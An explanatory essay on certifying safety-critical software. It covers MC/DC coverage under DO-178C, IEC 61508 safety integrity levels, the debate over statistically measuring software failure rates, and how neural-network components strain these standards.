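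MC/DC is also weak at checking numerical thresholds. It requires only one airspeed that makes `low_airspeed` true and one that makes it false. Readings of 10 and 300 knots would satisfy it, and both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed 180 knots for the threshold instead of 80. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below, at and just above the threshold.

Testing every combination of conditions would find the missing brackets, but n conditions have 2ⁿ combinations, so three conditions need eight tests and each added condition doubles the number. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a survey of logic expressions in five pieces of Level A airborne equipment from 1995. About four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, but 42 had more than 15, and two had 36 or more. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly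 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests.

### Code without a requirement

Coverage can reveal problems even when every test passes. Suppose a programmer wants to let mechanics try out the spoilers in a hangar and changes the line to this:

`landed = (weight_on_wheels AND (low_airspeed OR wheel_spin)) OR maintenance_mode`

No requirement mentions `maintenance_mode`, so the testers never set it to true. All four tests pass. Statement coverage is complete, and so is decision coverage, because `landed` has been both true and false. Only MC/DC shows that `maintenance_mode` never changed the outcome. If a fault in flight set it to true, the spoilers could deploy.

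The developers then have to explain the gap. Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible causes: weak tests, inadequate requirements, dead code and deactivated code. Developers should remove dead code, which is there by mistake. Deactivated code is included on purpose but should not run in this aircraft, perhaps because it serves another model, and the developers have to show that it cannot run there by accident. DO-178C added the wider term "extraneous code" for any code that nobody can trace to a requirement.

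If the mechanics need a maintenance mode, the requirements are incomplete. The developers should write the missing requirement, send it for safety assessment as a derived requirement and test it. The safety engineers might well insist on a further condition that blocks the mode in flight.

Coverage can also expose a coding error. In one of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is A AND (B XOR C), where XOR means exclusive or, and the programmer types B instead of A. The four tests written from the requirement all happen to give the right answers. They would achieve full MC/DC on correct code but don't on the faulty code, and an engineer who goes back to the requirement to look for the missing test will find the typing error.

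DO-178 does not accept a test as coverage if the developer wrote it to fit the code. Otherwise, a developer could close any coverage gap by reading the code and writing a test to match. A developer who takes the expected result from the code will expect `maintenance_mode` to release the spoilers, and will record a pass when it does.

Rushby argues that if tests written from the requirements have to exercise every condition in the code, the requirements must have nearly the same branches as the code. MC/DC therefore forces engineers to write very detailed requirements, as well as to test thoroughly and expose code that never runs. DO-178B does not state these purposes, and Rushby warns that somebody might replace MC/DC with another method that serves only one of them.

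A behaviour that everybody forgot leaves no gap in the coverage, because there is neither a requirement to test nor any code to run.

### IEC 61508 and safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, says the standard covers roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment. According to Ladkin, engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, whereas under the new standard they had to quantify a risk and reduce it to an acceptable level.

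IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, which are actions that equipment takes to control a hazard. Opening a relief valve when the pressure in a vessel passes 10 bar is one. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) with a numerical target for random hardware failures. There are two sets of targets, one for functions that act rarely and one for functions in frequent or continuous use:

| SIL | Chance of failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
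|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure would pass 10 bar once in 10 years, and the plant's owners and regulator will accept one burst vessel in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail to open at most once in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2.

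Engineers can check by calculation whether the hardware is good enough. Let λ be the hourly rate at which the sensor, computer and valve between them suffer a dangerous failure that nobody notices, and T the number of hours between full tests. A hidden failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval, and the chance of finding the system failed at a random moment is about

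λT/2

If λ is 4 in 10 million and the crew tests the system once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the result is 0.00175, or about 1 in 570. That just meets the target, and testing twice a year would halve the risk.

This calculation leaves out mistakes in the program. In *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin explains that IEC 61508 deliberately gives no probability for systematic failures. These include design faults in hardware, so the standard's distinction is between random and systematic failures, not between hardware and software. Instead of a probability, a component has a "systematic capability", a grade for how suitable it is for a function at a given SIL. A SIL 3 function can use a component with capability 3, but not one with capability 2 by itself.

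Developers justify a higher grade mainly by using more techniques and more demanding ones. Malm, Vuori and colleagues, in *Safety-critical software in machinery applications*, count more than 80 methods for programming and testing in the 2010 edition. Tables in the standard rate each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation for or against, or not recommended. MC/DC, for example, is recommended at SILs 1 to 3 and highly recommended at SIL 4. Developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique or using one marked "not recommended".

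The table for software architecture has an entry called "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which covers software that uses AI to anticipate faults and correct for them while the system is running. The technique has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is marked "not recommended" at SILs 2, 3 and 4. The entry is much narrower than a ban on AI, and it does not explain how to develop or check a learned component.

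The reason for this division is practical. Engineers have failure records for valves, but Ladkin (2011) writes that statistical methods cannot assess software at anything like the level people hope for in safety-critical systems. Ladkin adds that this is partly why the standard's software requirements mostly concern the development process. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) gives much the same explanation for software standards in general.

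Ladkin accepts the general idea but objects to how the tables work, because a developer can tick "formal methods" without showing what they achieved. Formal methods use mathematics to specify software or prove things about it. Ladkin imagines a summer intern who proves, as a college exercise, that a design meets its requirements. The company could tick the box even if the intern had misread the requirements or checked a design that wasn't the product's. DO-178 has less of this problem because most of its objectives concern results. An inspector can still tick those off carelessly.

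ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2011, adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. It has its own scale of automotive safety integrity levels, from A up to D. Engineers set the level according to how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in situations where that could happen, and whether the driver could still keep control.

### The 4+1 principles

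The three standards differ a good deal in vocabulary and detail. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, published in 2013, reduced what they have in common to four principles and a fifth that applies to all the others, which they numbered "4+1". In paraphrase:

1. Engineers should write safety requirements that deal with the ways in which the software could contribute to hazards in the whole system.
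2. They should keep the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones.
3. They should show that the software satisfies the requirements.
4. They should find any hazardous behaviour in the software and deal with it.

4+1. Their confidence in all this should be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

Under the first principle, Hawkins and colleagues want requirements to describe specific failures, which a tester can then try to provoke, rather than only demand that the software be correct. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration received reports of infusion pumps that registered one key press several times, so that a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour might get 100. A requirement to accept the typed rate correctly would be true but of little help. Developers who follow DO-178C receive their system requirements, and the safety assessment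 behind them, from a separate process, so the standard relies on others for much of this work. Holloway and Graydon list this reliance among their main observations about the document.

The standards are strongest on the third principle, and most of the landing detector's paperwork supports it. But testing can miss conditions that matter. Investigators of the 1999 loss of NASA's *Mars Polar Lander* thought its landing-detection software had probably shut down the descent engines too early. They found that engineers had not tested the software well enough against brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

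Hawkins and colleagues found the standards weakest on the fourth principle. All require developers to look for errors, but none gives much guidance on searching the software design for new hazards. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. An accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it and used a backup. But the designers had let the software lose its record of the failure whenever the unit restarted. When the backup also failed, the program went back to the first accelerometer and used its false readings. The crew disconnected the autopilot and returned safely. An engineer checking the code against its requirements could easily have passed it, because the danger came from a design decision whose effects nobody had worked out.

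Principle 4+1 is the reason for having DALs and SILs, though the standards rank software differently. Aviation standards rank it mainly by the severity of the outcome, IEC 61508 by how much the function has to reduce the risk, and ISO 26262 partly by the driver's chance of keeping control. The assurance a program needs also depends on its role in the wider system. Nothing could take over from the Boeing 777's primary flight computer if it failed completely, so its software needed the highest level of assurance. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hardwired system can shut down the reactor if the computerised one fails. Engineers judged the two systems to be independent, so they could accept less evidence for the software than if it had been the only protection.

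The second principle is harder to satisfy than it might seem from the trace data. Every standard calls for links between requirements, but a link records only that one requirement came from another. Hawkins and colleagues complain that the standards put too little weight on whether the derived requirement keeps the original's meaning. Malm and colleagues add that mistakes in requirements are difficult to find later, because testers and reviewers judge correctness against those requirements.

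On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The pilots expected a crosswind, so they came in slightly fast with the aircraft banked to the right, but the wind had shifted behind them. The aircraft touched down on one main leg. In Hawkins and colleagues' simplified account, the software released the spoilers only if each main leg carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it released the thrust reversers only on the weight condition. The second leg was still in the air, and the wheels on the first were sliding over standing water without spinning up. The pilots could not override the software. In the approximate timeline in Kelly's slides, *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, braking began 12 seconds after touchdown, almost a kilometre further along the 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft hit an embankment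 beyond the end, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The requirement to keep these devices locked until the aircraft was on the ground was sound, and the code did what its detailed requirements specified. Engineers made the mistake between the two, when they defined "on the ground" in a way that did not cover a fast landing on a flooded runway. The invented landing detector has the same weakness. If the aircraft is moving fast with both legs down and its wheels sliding on water, the detector receives the same inputs as in test TFF, for which the expected answer is "not landed".

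## Whether software failure can be measured, 1993 to today

DO-178 and IEC 61508 rely mainly on evidence of careful work rather than a measured failure rate for software. In 1993, two pairs of researchers calculated how much testing it would take to measure one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, both concluded that nobody could test enough to confirm the rates that aviation requires. Specialists still argue over whether a program has a failure rate at all, though few dispute the arithmetic.

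### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then exp(−λT), as it is for a valve or a relay. To show that the true rate is below λ, testers have to run the program for so long that a program with a rate of λ or worse would probably have failed. If α is the risk they will accept of passing such a program, they need

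exp(−λT) = α

and taking logarithms gives

T = −ln(α)/λ

For 99 per cent confidence α is 0.01, and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour therefore takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or some 525,000 years. At 95 per cent confidence it takes 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 525 years for 99 per cent confidence. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. If the program fails and somebody repairs it, the test has to start again, because the repaired program is a different one.

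Testing can show that software meets lower targets. For equipment that acts on demand, λ becomes the chance of failure per demand and T the number of demands. The pressure-relief system in the SIL 2 example is allowed to fail once in 500 demands, and about 2,300 tests without a failure would show with 99 per cent confidence that it meets that target. At one test a minute, that takes less than two days.

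Some programs can also run much faster in a test than in service, because the test can skip the idle time between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could go through enough inputs in 1.3 years to confirm a one in a billion chance of failure over ten hours. This doesn't help with flight controls, which take in about ten inputs a second or more and have no idle time to skip. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. In a retrospective two decades later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The limit is then how far anyone trusts the simulator and the software that checks the answers.

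### Debugging and track records

Developers repair programs as they test them, so another approach is to track how the failure rate falls and project it forward, using formulas that statisticians call reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli tried one on a program from an earlier experiment, which failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters. At ten inputs a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight means about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The curve reaches that rate after programmers have removed 23 bugs, but they would have to wait about 340,000 years for the twenty-third to appear.

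Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers first find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In a study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

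They also asked what a spotless test should lead an assessor to expect. For someone who starts with no opinion about the program, and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free, and the same confidence about the next billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. An assessor can be confident after a much shorter test, but mostly because they were already confident before it.

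Confidence in a program's reliability might come from the way its developers worked, as process-based assurance assumes. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a development method's past success can justify. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 11/12, so there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next program falls short. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has established that the ten earlier programs reached the required reliability, which nobody can measure.

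Littlewood and Strigini therefore criticized DO-178. In their paraphrase, the standard called for a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove that software met it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later acknowledged that some readers thought this a caricature. They advised designing aircraft and plants so that no program has to be that reliable. The British nuclear industry's guidelines took this approach and did not let a safety assessment assume that software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 46,000 successful tests would support that figure, and separate safety systems have to provide the rest of the protection.

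### Fixed faults and unpredictable inputs

These calculations assume that a program has a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that in most cases it does not, and that engineers have wrongly borrowed the idea from hardware.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out the case for using statistics. They agree that software fails systematically and that the same input always produces the same failure. But nobody knows when that input will arrive. They compare this with drawing balls from an urn. The colours of the balls are fixed, but the colour of the next one drawn is still a matter of chance. If a share p of the demands on a program lead to failure, and each demand is independent of those before it, the chance that the first failure comes on demand number k is

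(1 − p)^(k−1) × p

and on average it comes after 1/p demands. For a program that runs continuously, the same reasoning leads to the exponential law used for hardware.

Daniels and Tudor reply that a program often changes the contents of the urn as it runs. They imagine one that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every run. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter rolls over to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will run without fault for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

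The leap-day example is consistent with the statistics for a single copy. By the formula above, 35,040 failure-free hours show only that the program fails less than once in about 7,600 hours, and one failure every four years is well within that limit. The statistics become misleading when engineers add up the hours of many copies. A thousand copies would collect 35 million failure-free hours in the same four years, which would seem to show a rate below one failure in 7.6 million hours, and then all thousand would fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor make the general point that running a million copies for an hour each gives an engineer no information about the second hour.

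One such failure occurred in September 2004, when air traffic controllers in Palmdale, California, lost voice contact with high-altitude traffic over the south of the state. A countdown timer in their software had reached zero and shut the system down. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study, reports that the FAA knew about the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but that staff had not carried out the order. The backup system failed within a minute of taking over. On at least five occasions, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

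Ladkin and Littlewood would not apply their mathematics to that system either. They set strict conditions for using it:

- The program's output depends only on its current input, and it starts each run from the same known state.
- The chance of failure stays constant over time.
- Somebody detects and records every failure.
- The inputs in future use have exactly the same distribution as those in the records.
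- Nothing else in the surroundings, unnoticed by the people keeping the records, affects the program.

Some of their examples are as damaging as those of Daniels and Tudor. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. Records from normal service won't include that combination, so if it occasionally occurs in a new job, the program will fail there despite a perfect history. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Recording every failure is also difficult because a hardware breakdown can hide a software error that occurs in the same run, as *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out.

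Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a customer who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million hours without a failure. They say the customer cannot use that figure directly, because everything the system receives between starting up and shutting down counts as one input, and such a long sequence will almost certainly never recur exactly.

A program with a memory can still qualify if it wipes that memory after each job. Software that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to remember earlier readings, but the whole series can count as one input. Some nuclear protection systems work this way, responding to a short series of measurements and then resetting. Daniels and Tudor likewise accept that the assumptions might hold for a simple interlock with no memory. Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, similarly concludes in *The Utility and Practicality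 of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

The two sides are closer on the mathematics than their language suggests. They differ mainly over what to do when the conditions do not hold. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Their critics want better development practices, but calling one practice better than another means claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequency. Daniels and Tudor are more worried about false confidence. Companies are pressing regulators to accept off-the-shelf software in critical systems because it has run for a long time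 without trouble, and a number based on the wrong model helps them make that case.

Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument in principle, because a program that fails on leap days still has some chance of causing an accident, even if the simple formula gives the wrong probability. For most large programs, though, Daniels and Tudor are right that engineers cannot show that the conditions hold. Ladkin and Littlewood say much the same about operating systems.

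Daniels and Tudor would rather prove programs correct by formal methods. They report a trial on car software in which experimenters had planted 48 errors. Human reviewers and two software tools all found the 48. One of the tools, which Tudor's company makes, also found an error nobody had planted, and it took much less time. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that proofs are limited because they concern a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

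### What the two standards say

DO-178C rejects failure rates for software. It says the published methods for predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

IEC 61508 is less consistent. Its grades of systematic capability carry no probabilities, but it recommends statistical testing as one way to validate software, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. An annex, which is guidance and not a requirement, explains how to judge existing software by its history. These are its figures for 95 per cent confidence, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them, with the hours also converted into years:

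| SIL | Failure-free demands, for functions that act rarely | Failure-free hours, for continuous use | The same hours in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million | 342 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,200 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 342,000 |

Each figure corresponds to the lowest failure rate in the SIL's range, and showing the highest acceptable rate takes a tenth as much.

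Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because they found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They also found it odd that the standard as a whole requires software that carries out a safety function to be good enough to meet the function's numerical target, but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that it is. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so.

### The record of certified aircraft software

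Since nobody can measure the reliability of flight software in advance, its defenders point to its record in service. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Writing after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Daniels and Tudor made the narrower claim that no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. More than 27,000 commercial jets were then in service, and they concluded that nearly thirty years of experience showed the standard to be sufficient.

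The record is impressive, but it cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of the same type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours a year. It would have to fly for over 1,500 years without a software failure to reach the 4.6 billion hours needed, and manufacturers change the software long before that. Thirty years without a software failure would show, with 99 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below about 1 in 20 million hours.

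The record has not been perfect either. Rushby mentions an accident with serious injuries and several other incidents that involved software. In February 2005, for example, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine, and a second began to fluctuate. A fuel-management computer had failed, and the National Research Council reports that faulty logic left it in control even though its backup was working. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

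From such incidents Rushby estimates that recent flight software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He then asks how much of the credit belongs to DO-178B, using an idea that the computer scientists Bev Littlewood, Antonia Bertolino and Lorenzo Strigini had introduced. Careful development cannot show that a program fails at some particular low rate, but it can make it more likely that the program has no dangerous faults at all, in which case it never fails dangerously. This gives

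P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

where "imperfect" means that the program contains at least one fault that could cause a dangerous failure. Nuclear regulators assume that every program is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and rely on extensive random testing to keep the second below about 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1, by assuming that an imperfect program will fail. DO-178B would then have to make the chance of imperfection as low as one in a billion.

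Rushby doubts that it does. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, although they don't claim this testing as evidence under DO-178B, and he thinks it plausible that it keeps the second factor below 1 in 1,000. With a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, the first factor would then be about 1 in 10,000, meaning that about one Level A program in 10,000 has a dangerous fault. Rushby acknowledges that the derivation is rough, for instance because it mixes failures per hour with failures per demand. But the estimate shows how a standard could fall far short of one in a billion and still be part of a very safe industry.

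Rushby lists other things that could explain the good record: the industry's thorough investigation of accidents, its slow pace of change, the long experience of its few suppliers and the close watch that Boeing and Airbus kept on them. All these were present along with DO-178, and there is no comparable fleet of airliners whose developers ignored the standard. Companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a fault only when it causes an incident. Rushby concludes that nobody knows exactly how well DO-178B works, or why. He worried that manufacturers had begun to send software work to firms without the same traditions, which would matter a great deal if the good record came from those traditions rather than the standard.

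The National Research Council's committee took a similar view of certification in general, writing that evidence for its effectiveness was "hard to come by". It found that people in avionics held their process in high regard, while certification of software security had been "a dismal failure". In its full study, the committee advised developers to use good processes and testing but not to rely solely on them, because even the largest test suites in typical use are too small to give the confidence people want. It wanted developers to argue from evidence about the product itself. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) recommended the same approach. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little improvement, and they called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL shows about the finished system.

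Aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion, but DO-178C does not verify that software meets it. People still cite the aviation record as if it settled whether software failure can be measured. For example, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, takes the limit as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for very complex systems.

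### Correct software and wrong requirements

Daniels and Tudor's narrower wording of the safety record excludes the 737 MAX. Boeing equipped that aircraft with the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018 near Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

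Daniels and Tudor write that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly. Those requirements led it to push the nose fully down after a single sensor failed. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the reliance on one sensor and mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond among the factors in the first crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS movement without simulating the underlying sensor failure, which also set off several other cockpit alarms.

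Testing MCAS against those requirements would not have revealed the danger, because a tester who counted only departures from the specification as failures could have run it for 4.6 billion hours and recorded none. The formula for T works only if the people applying it have defined failure correctly. Rushby draws the same distinction between a correct program, which does what its written requirements specify, and a perfect one, which does what they should have specified.

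As with MCAS, the software on the A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993 met its requirements. Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo in July 2007. One of its thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot pulled back only the other engine's lever. The requirements called for both levers to be at idle or in reverse before the software would deploy equipment that slows the aircraft. The National Research Council describes a soldier in Afghanistan who entered the coordinates of an air strike into a satellite navigation receiver, changed its battery and then pressed "Fire". The designers had made the receiver reset to its own position after a battery change, and the strike reportedly killed three American soldiers.

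Rushby goes further, saying that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors, though his evidence is a small number of incident reports and what engineers have told him. The proportion may also partly reflect DO-178's success. If checking code against requirements removes nearly all the coding errors, most of the faults left will be in the requirements. But the pattern also appears in software still being tested. In 1993 Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied errors that engineers found while testing the *Voyager* and *Galileo* spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

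According to Rushby, the weak point is the step from an aircraft system's requirements to the requirements for its software. Engineers check this step, but the people who write the software requirements may not foresee a flooded runway or a broken sensor. Rushby suggests using formal methods to search the requirements for unsafe cases. He also suggests adding a separate, very simple program that checks for breaches of the aircraft's main safety requirements and, when it finds one, makes other systems ignore the software. Such a monitor would turn a dangerous action into a loss of function, but only if someone had written the right requirement for it.

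## Neural networks meet the software standards, 1990s to 2021

With a neural network, nobody writes the detailed requirements on which the software standards depend.

Researchers saw this difficulty long before self-driving cars made it urgent. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) gives NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System as an example of neural networks in an aircraft's inner control loop, which makes the rapid corrections that keep it steady. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) mentions a 1996 list of requirements for a standard covering neural networks in safety-critical uses. The list raised traceability indirectly as a problem but offered no solution. In 2005 Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, who later helped write the 4+1 principles, set out a safety argument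 for neural networks used to control aircraft engines. In the 2010s networks became much better at recognising objects in images, and carmakers wanted to use them in vehicles whose software had to follow ISO 26262.

### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reviewed the 75 software techniques in the car standard. They assumed that programmers would still write the overall architecture and connect the learned components by hand, so they focused on the 34 techniques for individual components. About 40 per cent of these did not apply to a learned component at all.

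Most of the techniques that carried over unchanged, such as testing values at the edges of a range, treat the component as a closed box. Fault injection also works, because a tester can break a network's connections or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which engineers read the code together, would need adapting. The rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no equivalent, since a network's weights have no names.

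The 40 per cent figure counts a naming rule and a major test equally. Part of the gap also has little to do with machine learning. The standard's techniques suit languages such as C, and Salay and colleagues noted that these techniques also fit some other mature styles of programming badly. They suggested that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software clearer, and let developers find a suitable way to achieve it.

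In a follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) weighted each method by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it. They then asked how many would still work if a component had no specification, or if nobody could interpret how it worked. "Verification" here means checking a design or its code, for example by inspection.

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
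|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A network that detects pedestrians usually has both problems, so a method must appear in both rows to work for it. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods appear in both.

Salay and colleagues also advised against "end-to-end" learning, in which a single network turns raw camera images into steering commands. Such a system has no separate parts for finding the lane or planning a path, so engineers cannot set separate requirements for those tasks. Even if someone worked out what different regions of the network did, retraining it on slightly different data could change what each region does.

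### Training data as low-level requirements

If nobody writes low-level requirements for a network, something else must determine its detailed behaviour. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), Banks and Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argue that the training data determine it. They see little difficulty with the training program, because engineers can write requirements for it and trace its code in the usual way. But the trained network's behaviour comes from the data, together with the learning algorithm and the network's structure.

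DO-178C has seven checks for low-level requirements, and Banks and Ashmore turned them into nine checks on data, numbered D1 to D9:

| Check on written low-level requirements | Corresponding checks on training data |
|---|---|
| They comply with the high-level requirements | There are enough data (D3), covering both normal and abnormal conditions (D5) |
| They are accurate and consistent | The data are correct in form and meaning (D4) and do not contradict one another (D6) |
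| They suit the computer that will run the software | The data suit that computer (D8) |
| Somebody can verify them | Somebody can verify the data (D9) |
| They conform to standards | The data conform to standards (D7) |
| They are traceable | The data relate to the intent of the high-level requirements (D1) |
| Their algorithms are correct | The data match that intent (D1), are free of bias (D2) and are correct in form and meaning (D4) |

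Every conventional check has at least one counterpart among the nine. Banks and Ashmore take this as a sign that the nine are necessary, but say it doesn't make them sufficient. All nine concern the data and the high-level requirements, because the paper covers only how high-level requirements become low-level ones. A team could therefore pass every check and still train a network that learned the wrong pattern from good data.

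Banks and Ashmore also compared machine learning with the 4+1 principles. They thought developers could still satisfy the first, by identifying safety requirements for the whole system, and 4+1, by matching their confidence to the risk. The other three suffer to some degree:

- **Principle 2, keeping the intent of requirements:** nobody can set out the exact behaviour in low-level requirements.
- **Principle 3, showing that the software satisfies them:** verification cannot confirm a behaviour that nobody has set out.
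- **Principle 4, finding hazardous behaviour:** engineers cannot predict what the network will do well enough to search for hazards.

The assessment of principle 4+1 seems too generous. Engineers can still work out how much confidence they need in a network, but much of the evidence for that confidence has to come from principles 2 to 4.

### A landing detector learned from examples

Banks and Ashmore illustrate their checks with an imaginary drone that lands on rough, unprepared strips. They suppose a weight-on-wheels switch would not work there, so the drone's designers instead feed four measurements into a neural network: vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. The high-level requirement is to classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed.

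The training data come from a light aircraft that has landed on many surfaces and in varied weather. Real landings are expensive, and few pilots would land with sensors deliberately broken, so a second program generates more examples from the recorded ones. This can widen any gaps in the recordings. If the aircraft flew mostly in dry weather, the generated landings will be mostly dry too, and the designers may have to forbid flights in other conditions until they have more data.

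The designers must also decide which sensor failures to include. Banks and Ashmore think it reasonable to train the network on cases where one of the four inputs is wrong, such as a height reading of 100 feet when the other three indicate a landing, but unreasonable to expect the network to handle cases where three fail together.

Some training examples may contradict others. In a very smooth landing on wet ground, the accelerometers hardly register a bump, and stray reflections may make the altimeter read high. The example is labeled "landing", but its measurements look like those from flight. More training cannot separate two situations that produce the same measurements, so the designers may have to add another sensor.

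The invented airliner detector was the single line `landed = weight_on_wheels AND (low_airspeed OR wheel_spin)`. It had a comparable weakness on a flooded runway, but a reviewer could find it by reading the line and asking what happens if the wheels slide. In the drone's detector, the same weakness would be certain landings missing from thousands of examples, and a reviewer would have to think of the missing case without a line of code to suggest it.

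The airliner's programmer also added a 0.2-second delay, and DO-178C required somebody to report it to the safety engineers as a derived requirement. The drone's network may acquire a similar delay or threshold during training, but nobody writes it down, so nobody reports it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from engineers in the French aviation, rail and car industries, lists this as an open problem: how to identify behaviour that training has added, judge whether it is safe, and accept or reject it.

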